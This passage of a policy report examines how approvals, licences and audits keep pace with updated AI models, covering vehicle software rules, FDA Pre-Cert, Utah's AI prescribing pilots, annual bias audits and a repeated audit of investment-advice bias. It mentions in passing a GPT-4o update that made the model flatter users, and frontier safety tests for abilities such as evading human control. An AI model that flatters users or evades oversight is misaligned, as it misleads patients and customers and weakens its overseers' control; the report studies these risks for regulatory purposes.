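3. Does it add, alter or enable a function that was missing or switched off at approval? Here the manufacturer must consider whether the approval documents need changing and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.
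4. Does it affect any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation?

If the update does not affect the approval, the manufacturer records its reasoning and can release the update. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one.

The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation concerned. For the high beams it would be an R48 number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer must change this number when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. An unchanged number therefore means the approval did not need changing, although the software may have changed several times.

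For AI, the most useful question is whether the old test results still apply to the updated vehicle. The retrained camera might recognise cars as well as before but take slightly longer to recognise motorcycles, with no change to the written specification. The manufacturer would probably have to repeat the tests to find out. If it skipped them and wrongly decided that the update had no effect, the identification number would stay the same and an inspector would see nothing unusual. The register would at least let an investigator establish which version was running during an accident.

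It is unclear how many authorities can see that register. Japan asks whether authorities other than the one that granted approval should have access, according to *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN working group document.

Countries also disagree about accepting one another's audits. GlobalAutoRegs records that in September 2025 several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of management-system certificates, although countries in this agreement normally accept one another's vehicle approvals. Industry representatives described cases in which automatic recognition could help. The record does not give the delegations' reasons, but one plausible reason is that the choice of assessor affects the result of an audit more than that of a brake test.

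Hosted AI models have nothing quite like the vehicle number, since even Anthropic's model IDs cover only the weights. A comparable number would also have to cover the router and safety filters, and deployers would need to be able to read it while the system was running.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to keep a patch from invalidating a product's certificate. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and generally supply security updates free of charge.

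The same Act regulates substantial modification, which it defines much as the AI Act does but by reference to its own cybersecurity requirements. Its preamble excludes security updates that reduce cybersecurity risk and do not change the product's intended purpose, so a manufacturer can make such fixes after sale, as the Act demands, without a new assessment.

Manufacturers must also issue security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. The maker of a home router can usually do this, but a provider that retrains a model to resist a jailbreak will probably change some of the model's other answers, so customers would receive the security fix and the behavioural change together. Blocking the jailbreak with a separate filter would be closer to an ordinary patch, though the filter might also block legitimate requests. The Act generally excludes stand-alone online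 services, so many hosted models may fall outside it.

### Pre-Cert: approving the company

In July 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could approve software companies instead of reviewing every medical product in full. Officials would carry out an "excellence appraisal" of a company's culture of quality and its record of monitoring its products. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA would next decide whether a given product needed review before sale, conduct a shorter review if it did, and then check data on how the product performed in use.

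This has an obvious attraction for software that changes every few weeks, because the company's status would outlast any one version. But the FDA never got far enough to find out whether it worked. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the report that closed the pilot, describes several obstacles:

- The pilot had only nine companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions.
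- The FDA could formally use the new approach only for devices on the De Novo route, so few products were available.
- Any special requirements that it wrote for a pilot device would also have applied to later equivalent devices, including those from companies it had never appraised.
- It could not require companies to supply information that existing law did not already demand. They volunteered a lot, but the FDA found it hard to combine into a consistent method.

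Every product in the tests still went through normal review. The FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was impractical under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation. Three US senators had already questioned the pilot's legal basis in 2018, according to Enzyme's *FDA Pilot SaMD Precertification Program Offers Few Insights* (2022), and RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had given an early warning and felt vindicated. Congress gave change plans a legal basis in 2022, but the pilot ended without one.

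Pre-Cert therefore provides little evidence on whether well-run companies release safer updates. In 2020 the FDA reported that it still needed more testing to understand how health benefits would appear in performance data. It also found that when reviewers received a summary of a company's appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents, the summary raised more questions than it answered. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report they could examine themselves.

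Even a careful company can release a bad update, as Anthropic did with the Claude Code memory bug and OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Either company might well have passed an appraisal of its general procedures that month. An appraisal also becomes less reliable if the engineers who impressed the officials leave, or if the company shortens testing in response to a competitor's release.

### Licensing medical AI like a clinician

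Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues for treating medical AI more like a practitioner. Device regulation suits a tool that reads CT scans, because testers can measure its performance on a finite set of tasks. A generative model may interpret laboratory results, adjust doses and advise patients, so Bressman sees it as more like a clinician. Doctors must complete required training and pass assessments before they practise, then remain under supervision and continue their education.

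Bressman thinks a written examination would not be enough, because a model can do well on test questions and still invent facts, flatter patients or give inconsistent answers. He wants common national standards and a central authority to oversee them. He cites American medical training as a precedent, since its quality varied widely until the Flexner Report exposed the problem in 1910 and encouraged reform.

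The comparison with doctors is weakest when the model changes. A doctor who renews a licence is the same person who earned it, with more experience. If a clinic replaced that doctor with somebody else who used the same name and licence number, the licensing board would treat it as fraud. A provider can openly do much the same thing by pointing a model alias at a new model. Testing a model for flattery before licensing it, as Bressman suggests, would not catch flattery introduced by a later update, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

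Some updates, such as a corrected drug list or a clearer explanation, are more like a training course for a doctor than like a new doctor, and no board re-examines doctors after each course. But a mistake introduced by an update can affect every patient who uses the system from that day, while one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone beyond proposals and is testing AI prescribing. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state can temporarily change how it applies a rule to one AI product, under supervision. The state's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs but cannot start new ones or prescribe controlled substances.

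On 5 October 2026 Utah approved a second pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla's parent company, grants relief from certain rules for twelve months and states that this is not an endorsement of the technology. Such permissions are not licences in the usual sense. Nolla must follow the methods in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Whether a new model needs an amendment depends on how precisely the proposal describes the old one. Replacing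 the model changes the agreed method if the proposal names a model and version, but if it describes only "an AI system", Nolla could argue that nothing has changed.

Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bases the level of physician review on the number of patients. Physicians check prescription renewals before they reach the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, review every decision after the fact for the next 1,000, and then review 5–10% each month. A change of model does not move the system from one stage to another. Yet the proposal also includes a promise to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so Doctronic expects the system to change while the count continues.

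Some protections would still work after a model change. Doctronic has to log every decision and report to the state each month how often its AI and the physicians agreed. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician. If a new model made obvious mistakes, the agreement rate should fall, but by then the state would learn of this from a small sample.

The pilot has drawn criticism for other reasons. In an April 2026 letter, the state medical board recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 board members signed the letter. State officials replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation. Michelle Mello of Stanford says in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that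 the pilot has meaningful safeguards, but TechTarget reports that she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a patient is harmed. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) expects Utah to need licensing rules for AI prescribers once the pilot ends.

### What a clean record proves after a model change

Suppose physicians find no serious error among Nolla's first 100 patients. The state can then be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 3%, by the approximation used for emergencies in the previous section. If physicians have still found none after 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. This is reasonable evidence for relaxing supervision if later patients resemble the first 500 and the same model treats them.

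If Nolla replaces the model after the 500th patient, the record is still some evidence about the parts that stayed the same, such as the identity checks, the link to the pharmacy and the physicians' procedures. The short list of treatments also limits how much harm a bad decision can do. But the record is much weaker evidence about the new model's judgement, because no physician has reviewed any of its decisions.

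The weekly sample would be a slow way to find out. If the system writes 500 prescriptions a week, physicians check 20 of them, and the new model makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases, about ten patients a week will receive a bad prescription. A week's sample has about a 33% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). The cumulative chance would pass 95% after eight weeks, when about 80 patients would have been affected. Under the first stage of review, a physician would see each of these prescriptions before the patient did.

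Returning a model to the first stage after every update would protect patients, but a company that updated its model each month might never leave that stage, which would give it a reason to postpone improvements. A better rule would base the amount of new supervision on the result of a test.

Software has an advantage over a doctor here because Nolla can run the new model on the first 500 cases overnight and compare its decisions with those the physicians accepted. If the two models agree on nearly all the cases, physicians might approve the next 20 or 30 prescriptions before returning to the weekly sample. If they disagree often, the company should start again with 100 new patients.

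Replaying stored conversations cannot fully test a new model, because it might ask a patient different questions and the stored conversation would not contain the answers. For example, a model that failed to ask about pregnancy could look safe on old cases in which the previous model had already asked. Nolla would therefore also need some tests with people playing patients.

### Registration before licensing

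An authority can suspend a licence only if officials and customers can identify the system that holds it. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments should build registers before they settle the harder question of what standards AI must meet. States already register companies, cars, pesticides and doctors, but the United States has no register specifically for AI.

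In 2023, Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a registration scheme for the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, tests and known risks, but would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, perhaps each time their software called it. Suspending the registration would then stop them from using the model.

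Hadfield argues for registering AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, mainly for the sake of accountability. An agent might order goods, hire workers and sign contracts over several days. A supplier who doesn't get paid needs to know whom to sue, and the user behind the agent may be impossible to find. Companies already have to register an address for receiving legal papers. Hadfield wants a similar public record linking each agent to a responsible person or company, unless the law eventually lets agents own property and be sued themselves. If legislators later set standards for how developers train agents or what agents may do, the government could enforce them by revoking registration.

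Registration that survives updates makes it easier to find somebody to sue. A company remains liable for its contracts after replacing all its staff, and an agent's owner should remain liable after giving it a new model. Evidence of the agent's competence carries over less easily. Hadfield points out that outsiders who evaluate a private model over the internet can hardly tell whether its provider has since modified it, or which model received a particular prompt.

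A register that supported licensing would therefore need a history of versions as well as a permanent name. The vehicle regulation already combines a readable number with a register of the software it refers to. Nolla's prescriber could have one permanent entry, with a dated line for each combination of model, instructions and filters. Each line would give the number of patients whose prescriptions physicians had reviewed under that combination. A state official could then see that a system with 5,000 patients had treated only 40 with its current model.

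Hadfield's proposal would have to manage the disruption caused by the off-switch. Suspending one widely used model would stop every product that depended on it, including some that were working well. A hospital that relied on one of these products would need notice or a fallback, and both are hard to arrange in an emergency.

### Paperwork and unpatched faults

Critics of approving processes or firms object that it rewards companies for good documents, whatever their products do. In *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2022) complained that the FDA's final report on Pre-Cert mentioned 250 performance indicators and metrics but seemed to contain no key findings. He allowed that he might not understand the FDA's language, but his complaint is fair because the pilot did not establish that companies with better indicators had safer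 products.

Hadfield gives a deeper reason for doubt, which is that companies that write their own risk plans and then show that they follow them also decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield thinks this can work in food safety, where people understand the risks well. An inspector at a cannery knows what temperature kills the bacteria and can check the thermometer. There is no comparable figure for flattery or bad medical advice at an AI company, so complete records may show only that the company followed its own plan.

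The best argument against approving versions is that it leaves known faults in place. CDT's evidence on voting machines strongly supports this, as does the queue of encryption modules awaiting approval. Delay also increases the danger, because attackers study each new patch to find the hole it closes. CDT notes that security staff call the day after Microsoft's monthly updates "Exploit Wednesday". A voting machine that cannot install a patch therefore becomes easier to attack once Microsoft publishes it.

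This reply is convincing for security patches but less so for new AI models. A patch usually fixes one known vulnerability, and engineers can inspect the changed code. A new model may correct a known fault and introduce several that nobody has found yet. AI providers can also return to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, a remedy that voting-machine vendors often lacked. A version licence could allow this without a new review, because the authority has already approved the older version. Similarly, Regulation 156 requires that a vehicle be able to restore its previous software or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails.

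NIST's advice to patch first and validate afterwards for urgent repairs seems right for AI as well. The validation needs a deadline, or companies will have little reason to complete it. "Urgent" also needs a narrow definition, because a provider could describe almost any new model as safer than the last.

Process approval would be more convincing if authorities also tested results. An authority could take a random sample of the updates that the manufacturer had recorded as having no effect on approval and repeat the relevant tests on the versions before and after each one. If the manufacturer had misclassified one update in ten, a sample of 20 would include at least one mistake about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), though the tests would still have to be good enough to reveal it. Hadfield would go further and license private regulators, which would set technical requirements for AI companies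 and keep their own licences only if they achieved outcomes the government had chosen.

Both ideas require access to old versions. A carmaker can archive earlier software and load it into a test vehicle, but a company that rents its model depends on its supplier for that access.

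## Audits and how long their findings stay true

An audit result describes one system on one date, but applicants and regulators usually want to know about the tool in use now. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines the *temporal validity* of a result as the period during which it still accurately describes what the audited model name returns.

Two audit findings about the same model can stay true for different lengths of time. An update might halve a model's preference for graduates of famous universities without removing it. The auditor's finding that the preference exists would still be true, but the report's figure for its size would be wrong.

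Two American laws set a fixed one-year interval for audits, New York City's for hiring tools and Illinois's for the largest AI developers.

### New York City's annual bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers from screening candidates in the city with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers software that uses AI or statistical modelling to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the latest audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

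The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor must also compare racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women and white men. There is no pass mark. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although anti-discrimination laws still apply.

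Neither the law nor the city's rule requires a new audit when the tool changes. A lawyer could argue that a tool with a new model is no longer the tool the auditor tested, but the text contains no test a court could use to decide this. The published summary need not name a model version either. Employers must publish the tool's "distribution date", but the department defines this as the date the employer began using the tool. It stays the same when the provider updates the model, so readers can't use it to identify which release the auditor tested.

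Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning the tool's results for real applicants, but the department does not specify which months the data must cover. If the logistics firm had screened applicants through OpenAI's alias chat-latest from July to November 2026, its data would mix the decisions of four models. The newest arrived on 24 November, so a bias in that model would affect only the last few days of data and hardly change the average. An audit that was accurate for the five months as a whole could therefore mislead readers about the model in use when the auditor signed it.

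The penalties depend on the audit's age, even if the model has changed since. A first violation costs up to $500, later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that kept using its tool for ten days after the audit expired could owe up to $14,000. If the provider replaced the model the day after the audit, the employer would owe nothing under this rule for the rest of the year.

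A fixed interval is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to compare two dates. But the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department to become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. More enforcement should mean fewer missing audits, but a year-old audit would still not describe a model that has since been replaced.

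### Illinois's annual audit of AI developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of a developer's conduct if the developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require them.

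Each year, the developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. These are published documents that explain how developers assess and manage catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

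Such a report stays true after the model is updated. If the auditor finds that in 2028 a developer carried out every assessment its framework required, ten new releases do not change that. But the finding is only indirect evidence about any of those models, because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

Developers must also publish a report on risks and tests when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. Each developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. An auditor can check that the developer applied its definition consistently, but the Act sets no minimum for the definition. A developer with a narrow definition could make many updates without publishing a report and still pass its audit.

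Critics of the bill were more concerned about the auditors. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, who saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Lawmakers then added requirements, and under the final Act auditors must be technically competent and have no financial ties to the developer. The industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions. The concern is reasonable because, as TechSpective's *Why AI Will Humble Regulators* notes, national standards for such judgements do not yet fully exist.

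### The same audit a year later

Facchini tested how well a bias audit's findings hold up after a year. In the study's scenario, an investment fund asks a language model whether to fund a startup and with how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitches differed only in the founder's name, matching pronouns and university. The 36 names each signalled a gender and one of six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run put 216 founder profiles to a model 25 times, giving 5,400 answers.

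Facchini audited four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models again on the original pitch and five new pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls.

By the second round, only one of the first four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 snapshot of 14 April 2025, was still available to Facchini under its name. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it from the service used in the first audit.

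The extra amount GPT-4.1 offered elite graduates over other founders fell from about 17,000 euros in 2025 to about 13,000 in 2026. The model also favoured French names over white American ones in 2025 but not in 2026. Facchini measured nine such effects, which together differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). A difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 times if nothing had changed.

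No single effect was statistically significant under the strictest test. This test treats each founder's name as one unit of evidence, because 150 answers about the same name describe only one founder, and it corrects for testing nine effects at once. With only six names for each origin, the test could easily miss a real change. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that the pattern changed but weak evidence about which effects changed.

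Repeating the audit five weeks later helps to separate a change in a model from ordinary variation. GPT-4.1's preference for elite graduates barely moved between September and October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although its name had not changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had varied almost as much within a single run. Facchini repeated the audit only once for each model, so it is unclear whether Claude's rise came from an update or from chance.

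All 16 runs on the original pitch favoured elite graduates, by between 0.17 and 0.88 standard deviations. The preference also appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch that Facchini tested in October, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, since investors might have good reasons for it. He needed an effect large and common enough to follow over time.

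### Successors with the same bias in a different form

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with the newer model from the same provider. The nine effects differed in every pair, but only OpenAI's two models answered on the same day. In the other three pairs, the models answered a year apart, so the differences might not come from the change of model alone.

An auditor who looked only at the amounts founders received would have reported an improvement after an update to DeepSeek's models. Among founders who received money, the gap between elite and other graduates fell from about 30,400 to 9,400 euros, but the gap in the chance of getting any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

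From Mistral's older model to its newer one, the gap narrowed from about €24,100 to €19,700, although the change was small enough to be chance. Measured in standard deviations, the gap more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. Anyone who repeats an audit therefore needs to keep the original measure and a record of the raw results, or a change of method may be mistaken for a change in the model.

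Facchini calls the resulting theory *evidence anchoring*. A whole class of models may share a bias, perhaps because companies train them on similar data, but the evidence of it applies only to the model that was audited. When the provider changes that model, the audit can become outdated even though the bias remains. The theory is plausible, but Facchini developed it after seeing the results of the first two rounds, so they are consistent with it but do not test it independently.

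The study has other weaknesses. Facchini did not record which model answered each request in 2025, so the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the program that sent the requests. The instructions were identical in both years, so they did not cause the change, but Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or served a different model under the same name. Nobody checked whether readers would associate the names with the intended genders and origins. All the results come from one task, so hiring tools might change more or less than these results suggest.

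### Notice periods and contracts

An employer could plan its audits around updates if providers promised to announce them. In October 2026, Facchini reviewed 43 passages from six companies' public documents and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. All six companies reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

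Most of the companies state a notice period in documentation that they can edit at any time. Anthropic's 60-day period, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms.

| Company | Stated minimum for generally available models | Notice before withdrawing the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
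| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Facchini found only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the minimum notice stated in their own policies. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that the GPT-4.1 snapshot would shut down on 14 January 2027. It did not invoke the exceptions in its policy or give any other reason for the short notice. Two cases do not establish a general habit, but they show that an employer should not rely on the stated minimum.

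None of these notice periods covers the year between two annual audits, as Facchini points out, but they only need to give the employer enough time to test the replacement before switching. Three months would probably be enough for most hiring tools. The bigger problem is that nobody has to use the time for an audit.

Redirects leave less time. Together AI states a minimum of three days for them. On 8 October 2026, Google recorded in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

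Providers usually give no advance notice when they change how they serve a model. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Such a change could explain the GPT-4.1 results, but no document records one on a particular date between the two audits.

### How much of the year an annual audit covers

A simple calculation shows how quickly an annual audit could go out of date. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that updates arrive at random, on average k times a year, and that any update ends the match between the audit and the model in use. The chance that no update has arrived after t years is e^(−kt). Averaged over the year, this gives the expected share of the year in which the audit describes the current version:

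(1 − e^(−k)) ÷ k

| Average updates a year (k) | Share of the year covered | Chance that the audit is still current after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 4 | 25% | 2% |
| 12 | 8% | Almost none |

Between June and November 2026, OpenAI switched chat-latest to a new model at a rate of about seven times a year. At that rate, the findings of an annual audit would describe the current model for only about 14% of the year. For an employer that pinned a snapshot, the share would be much higher if only changes to the weights mattered, but changes to the servers could also make the findings out of date.

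More frequent audits help less than one might expect. If the auditor returns every T years, kT replaces k in the formula. With four updates a year, an employer that paid for quarterly audits instead of annual ones would have a current audit only 63% of the time. Monthly audits would raise the share to about 85%.

Real updates are less random than this, because providers often release models in clusters and announce some of them in advance. The formula also assumes that the audit is fully up to date on its first day, which is unlikely if the auditor used several months of historical data.

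### Why many findings last longer than the formula suggests

The formula measures how long the version stays the same, but an update may leave the audited property unchanged. If only a share q of updates, randomly distributed among the rest, changes the finding enough to matter, the effective rate is qk. With twelve updates a year, of which one in ten matters, the audit would cover about 58% of the year, compared with 8% if every update mattered.

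A finding that holds for a whole class of models can last even longer. Facchini's first audit found that these models favour elite graduates, which remained true throughout the next thirteen months even though three of the four models disappeared, but its figure of 17,000 euros was wrong within a year. General findings tend to outlast precise ones, which is awkward for New York's audits because their main result is a ratio given to two or three decimal places.

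The study shows that a bias persisted, but most employers hope to rely on an audit that found no problem, and the study does not show that such a finding lasts. GPT-4.1's preference for French names was present one year and gone the next, and a preference could presumably appear in the same way. An employer whose tool showed no gap between men and women therefore cannot assume that the next model will show none.

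Facchini argues that drift is normal, so anyone who claims that an audit is still valid should have to prove it. This makes sense when an employer uses a clean report in its defence, but less sense when the report found serious bias, because the employer could then dismiss last year's bad result by pointing to an update. In that case, the employer should have to show that the bias has gone.

### Keeping audit findings up to date

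Facchini proposes version records, audits after changes and audits of model classes, but has not tried any of them. A fourth method, the no-regression test, checks whether an updated model performs worse than the old one. The four methods differ in cost, and a different party would probably be responsible for each.

| Repair | Main cost | Who would probably pay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version record in every response | Changes to the provider's software, and storage | Provider and employer | May not show changes to filters or servers |
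| New audit after each change | Auditor's time, multiplied by the number of updates | Employer | Needs somebody to notice the change |
| No-regression test | Running two models, and human judgement on some cases | Employer or provider | Needs the old model or its stored answers |
| Audit of a model class | Testing many models | Regulator or a group of companies | The next model may be an exception |

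A version record would state which model the program requested, which one answered and a *fingerprint* that identifies the system configuration. It would show when an audit needed rechecking, but not whether its findings still applied. Facchini's study supports keeping such a record, because nobody can now establish what answered the 2025 requests.

The record has to cover more than the model's name. From September 2026 Facchini logged the name each provider returned, and it always matched the name requested, even when Claude's results changed between September and October. A fingerprint that covered filters and infrastructure would be more useful, but a provider would have to decide which changes were large enough to alter it. Employers would also have to keep a record of their own instructions, since a record of the model would not show changes to the scoring rules.

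Audits after each model change would fit the problem better than annual ones. Facchini suggests a new audit whenever there is a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint. But the provider's updates would then determine how often the employer pays for an audit, and twelve updates a year could mean twelve audits. This would give employers good reason to pin snapshots, which would delay improvements as well as other changes.

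A cheaper arrangement would combine a full annual audit with a short test after each change. The employer could send the same stored CVs to the new model under men's and women's names and call in the auditor only if the results for the two differed by more than an agreed limit. Checking this would be harder for a city inspector than comparing two dates, so the employer would have to keep the results. Unannounced changes would still require the repeated outside testing described earlier.

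### Labelling only the disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a cheaper way to run such tests. Labels, which are human judgements of what the right answer was, are often the expensive part of measuring accuracy. If the old and new models give the same answer to an application, they are both right or both wrong, so that application cannot contribute to a difference in accuracy. Labels are therefore needed only for the applications on which the models disagree.

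The method works in two stages:

1. Both models process the same applications, and the tester counts how often they disagree. If they disagree on less than 1% of cases, accuracy cannot have fallen by 1 percentage point, so the update passes a one-point limit without any labels.
2. If they disagree more often, people label a sample of the disagreements until the evidence shows either that the loss is below the limit or that the new model is worse.

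Let ρ be the share of cases on which the models disagree and ε the largest loss the employer will accept. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the number of labels grows with ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for a random sample of all cases. This reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ρ. If the models disagree on a tenth of applications, the employer needs roughly a tenth as many labels.

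Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and updated models. It approved 56% of harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. It detected 98.6% of the harmful updates and raised no false alarms. The tester can check the results continuously and stop once they are clear, without increasing the stated error rate. However, the language models tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and all of them performed classification tasks.

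A test of overall accuracy could miss a growing gap between the selection rates of men and women, but the same idea can bound the change in that gap without labels. If the update changes the decision for 1% of men and 1% of women, the gap can move by at most two percentage points. The employer could carry over last year's finding with that margin added. A model that chooses its words partly at random may decide the same case differently each time, so the employer should first run the old model twice and measure how many decisions change.

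The method does not cover long written answers, because two answers can be worded differently and still be equally good. It is also harder to use after a sudden redirect, because the comparison then depends on stored applications and scores.

Small losses can still add up if the employer compares each new model only with the previous one, so it should also keep the originally audited model's answers for comparison.

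### Auditing a class of models

An audit of a whole class of models would test for the same property in a provider's successive models, or in models from several providers. If every model had the property, a regulator could reasonably expect the next one to have it too, and could act without waiting for an employer's audit.

The prediction is less certain than "16 out of 16" suggests, because Facchini's 16 runs used only ten different models. If those ten were a random sample of similar models, up to about 26% of such models could still lack the preference, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The real uncertainty is larger, because the sample was not random and models from one provider probably resemble each other.

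A class audit is therefore better for deciding where to look than for clearing a particular tool. A regulator that knew most models favoured elite graduates could tell every employer to test for that preference, but it could not certify that the logistics firm's tool was free of it, because the firm's instructions and choice of model might alter the preference.

### Who pays

New York City makes the employer responsible for the audit, even though the provider decides how often the model changes. Vendors may commission an audit of their own tool, and several employers can pool their data for a single audit, which spreads the cost. But an employer can rely on pooled data only if it contributed its own or is using the tool for the first time. The limit is sensible because two employers can give the same model very different instructions.

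In Illinois the developer pays the auditor, but the Act forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses whom to hire each year, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the developer.

For rented models, dividing the work between the provider and the employer would probably cost less than making one of them do everything. A provider knows when it has changed something and can tell thousands of customers at once, so each employer doesn't have to discover the change separately. But the provider does not know what instructions the logistics firm has written or who applies for its jobs, so the firm still has to run the test on its own tool.

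## Safety evaluations of frontier models and what triggers a new one

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether the largest AI developers followed their own safety frameworks. In its framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for, when it tests and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. These abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and evading human control. The developer usually also decides whether an existing model has changed enough to need testing again.

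### From candidate model to system card

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. When one is nearly ready for release, staff and sometimes outside experts test it for dangerous abilities. They often also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Managers compare the results with the framework's thresholds and decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The developer then publishes a system card.

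The EU's Code of Practice sets out a similar process in detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on models that could pose systemic risk. A signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases such a model. The report must include the relevant test results, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the system prompt. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it has already explained in an interim report why the risks are acceptable.

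The Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4, and that safety tests often used an earlier checkpoint instead of the model customers received. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. That may be true, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without test results for both.

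Even a test of the final checkpoint provides only indirect evidence about the effects of later changes to tools, filters, prompts or default effort.

### How a model gains abilities without new training

A model with unchanged weights can become more capable when people find better ways to use it. The simplest way is to use more computation on each answer. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 fixed 72.5% of the software faults in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, and 79.4% when it made several attempts at each fault and a selection procedure picked the best.

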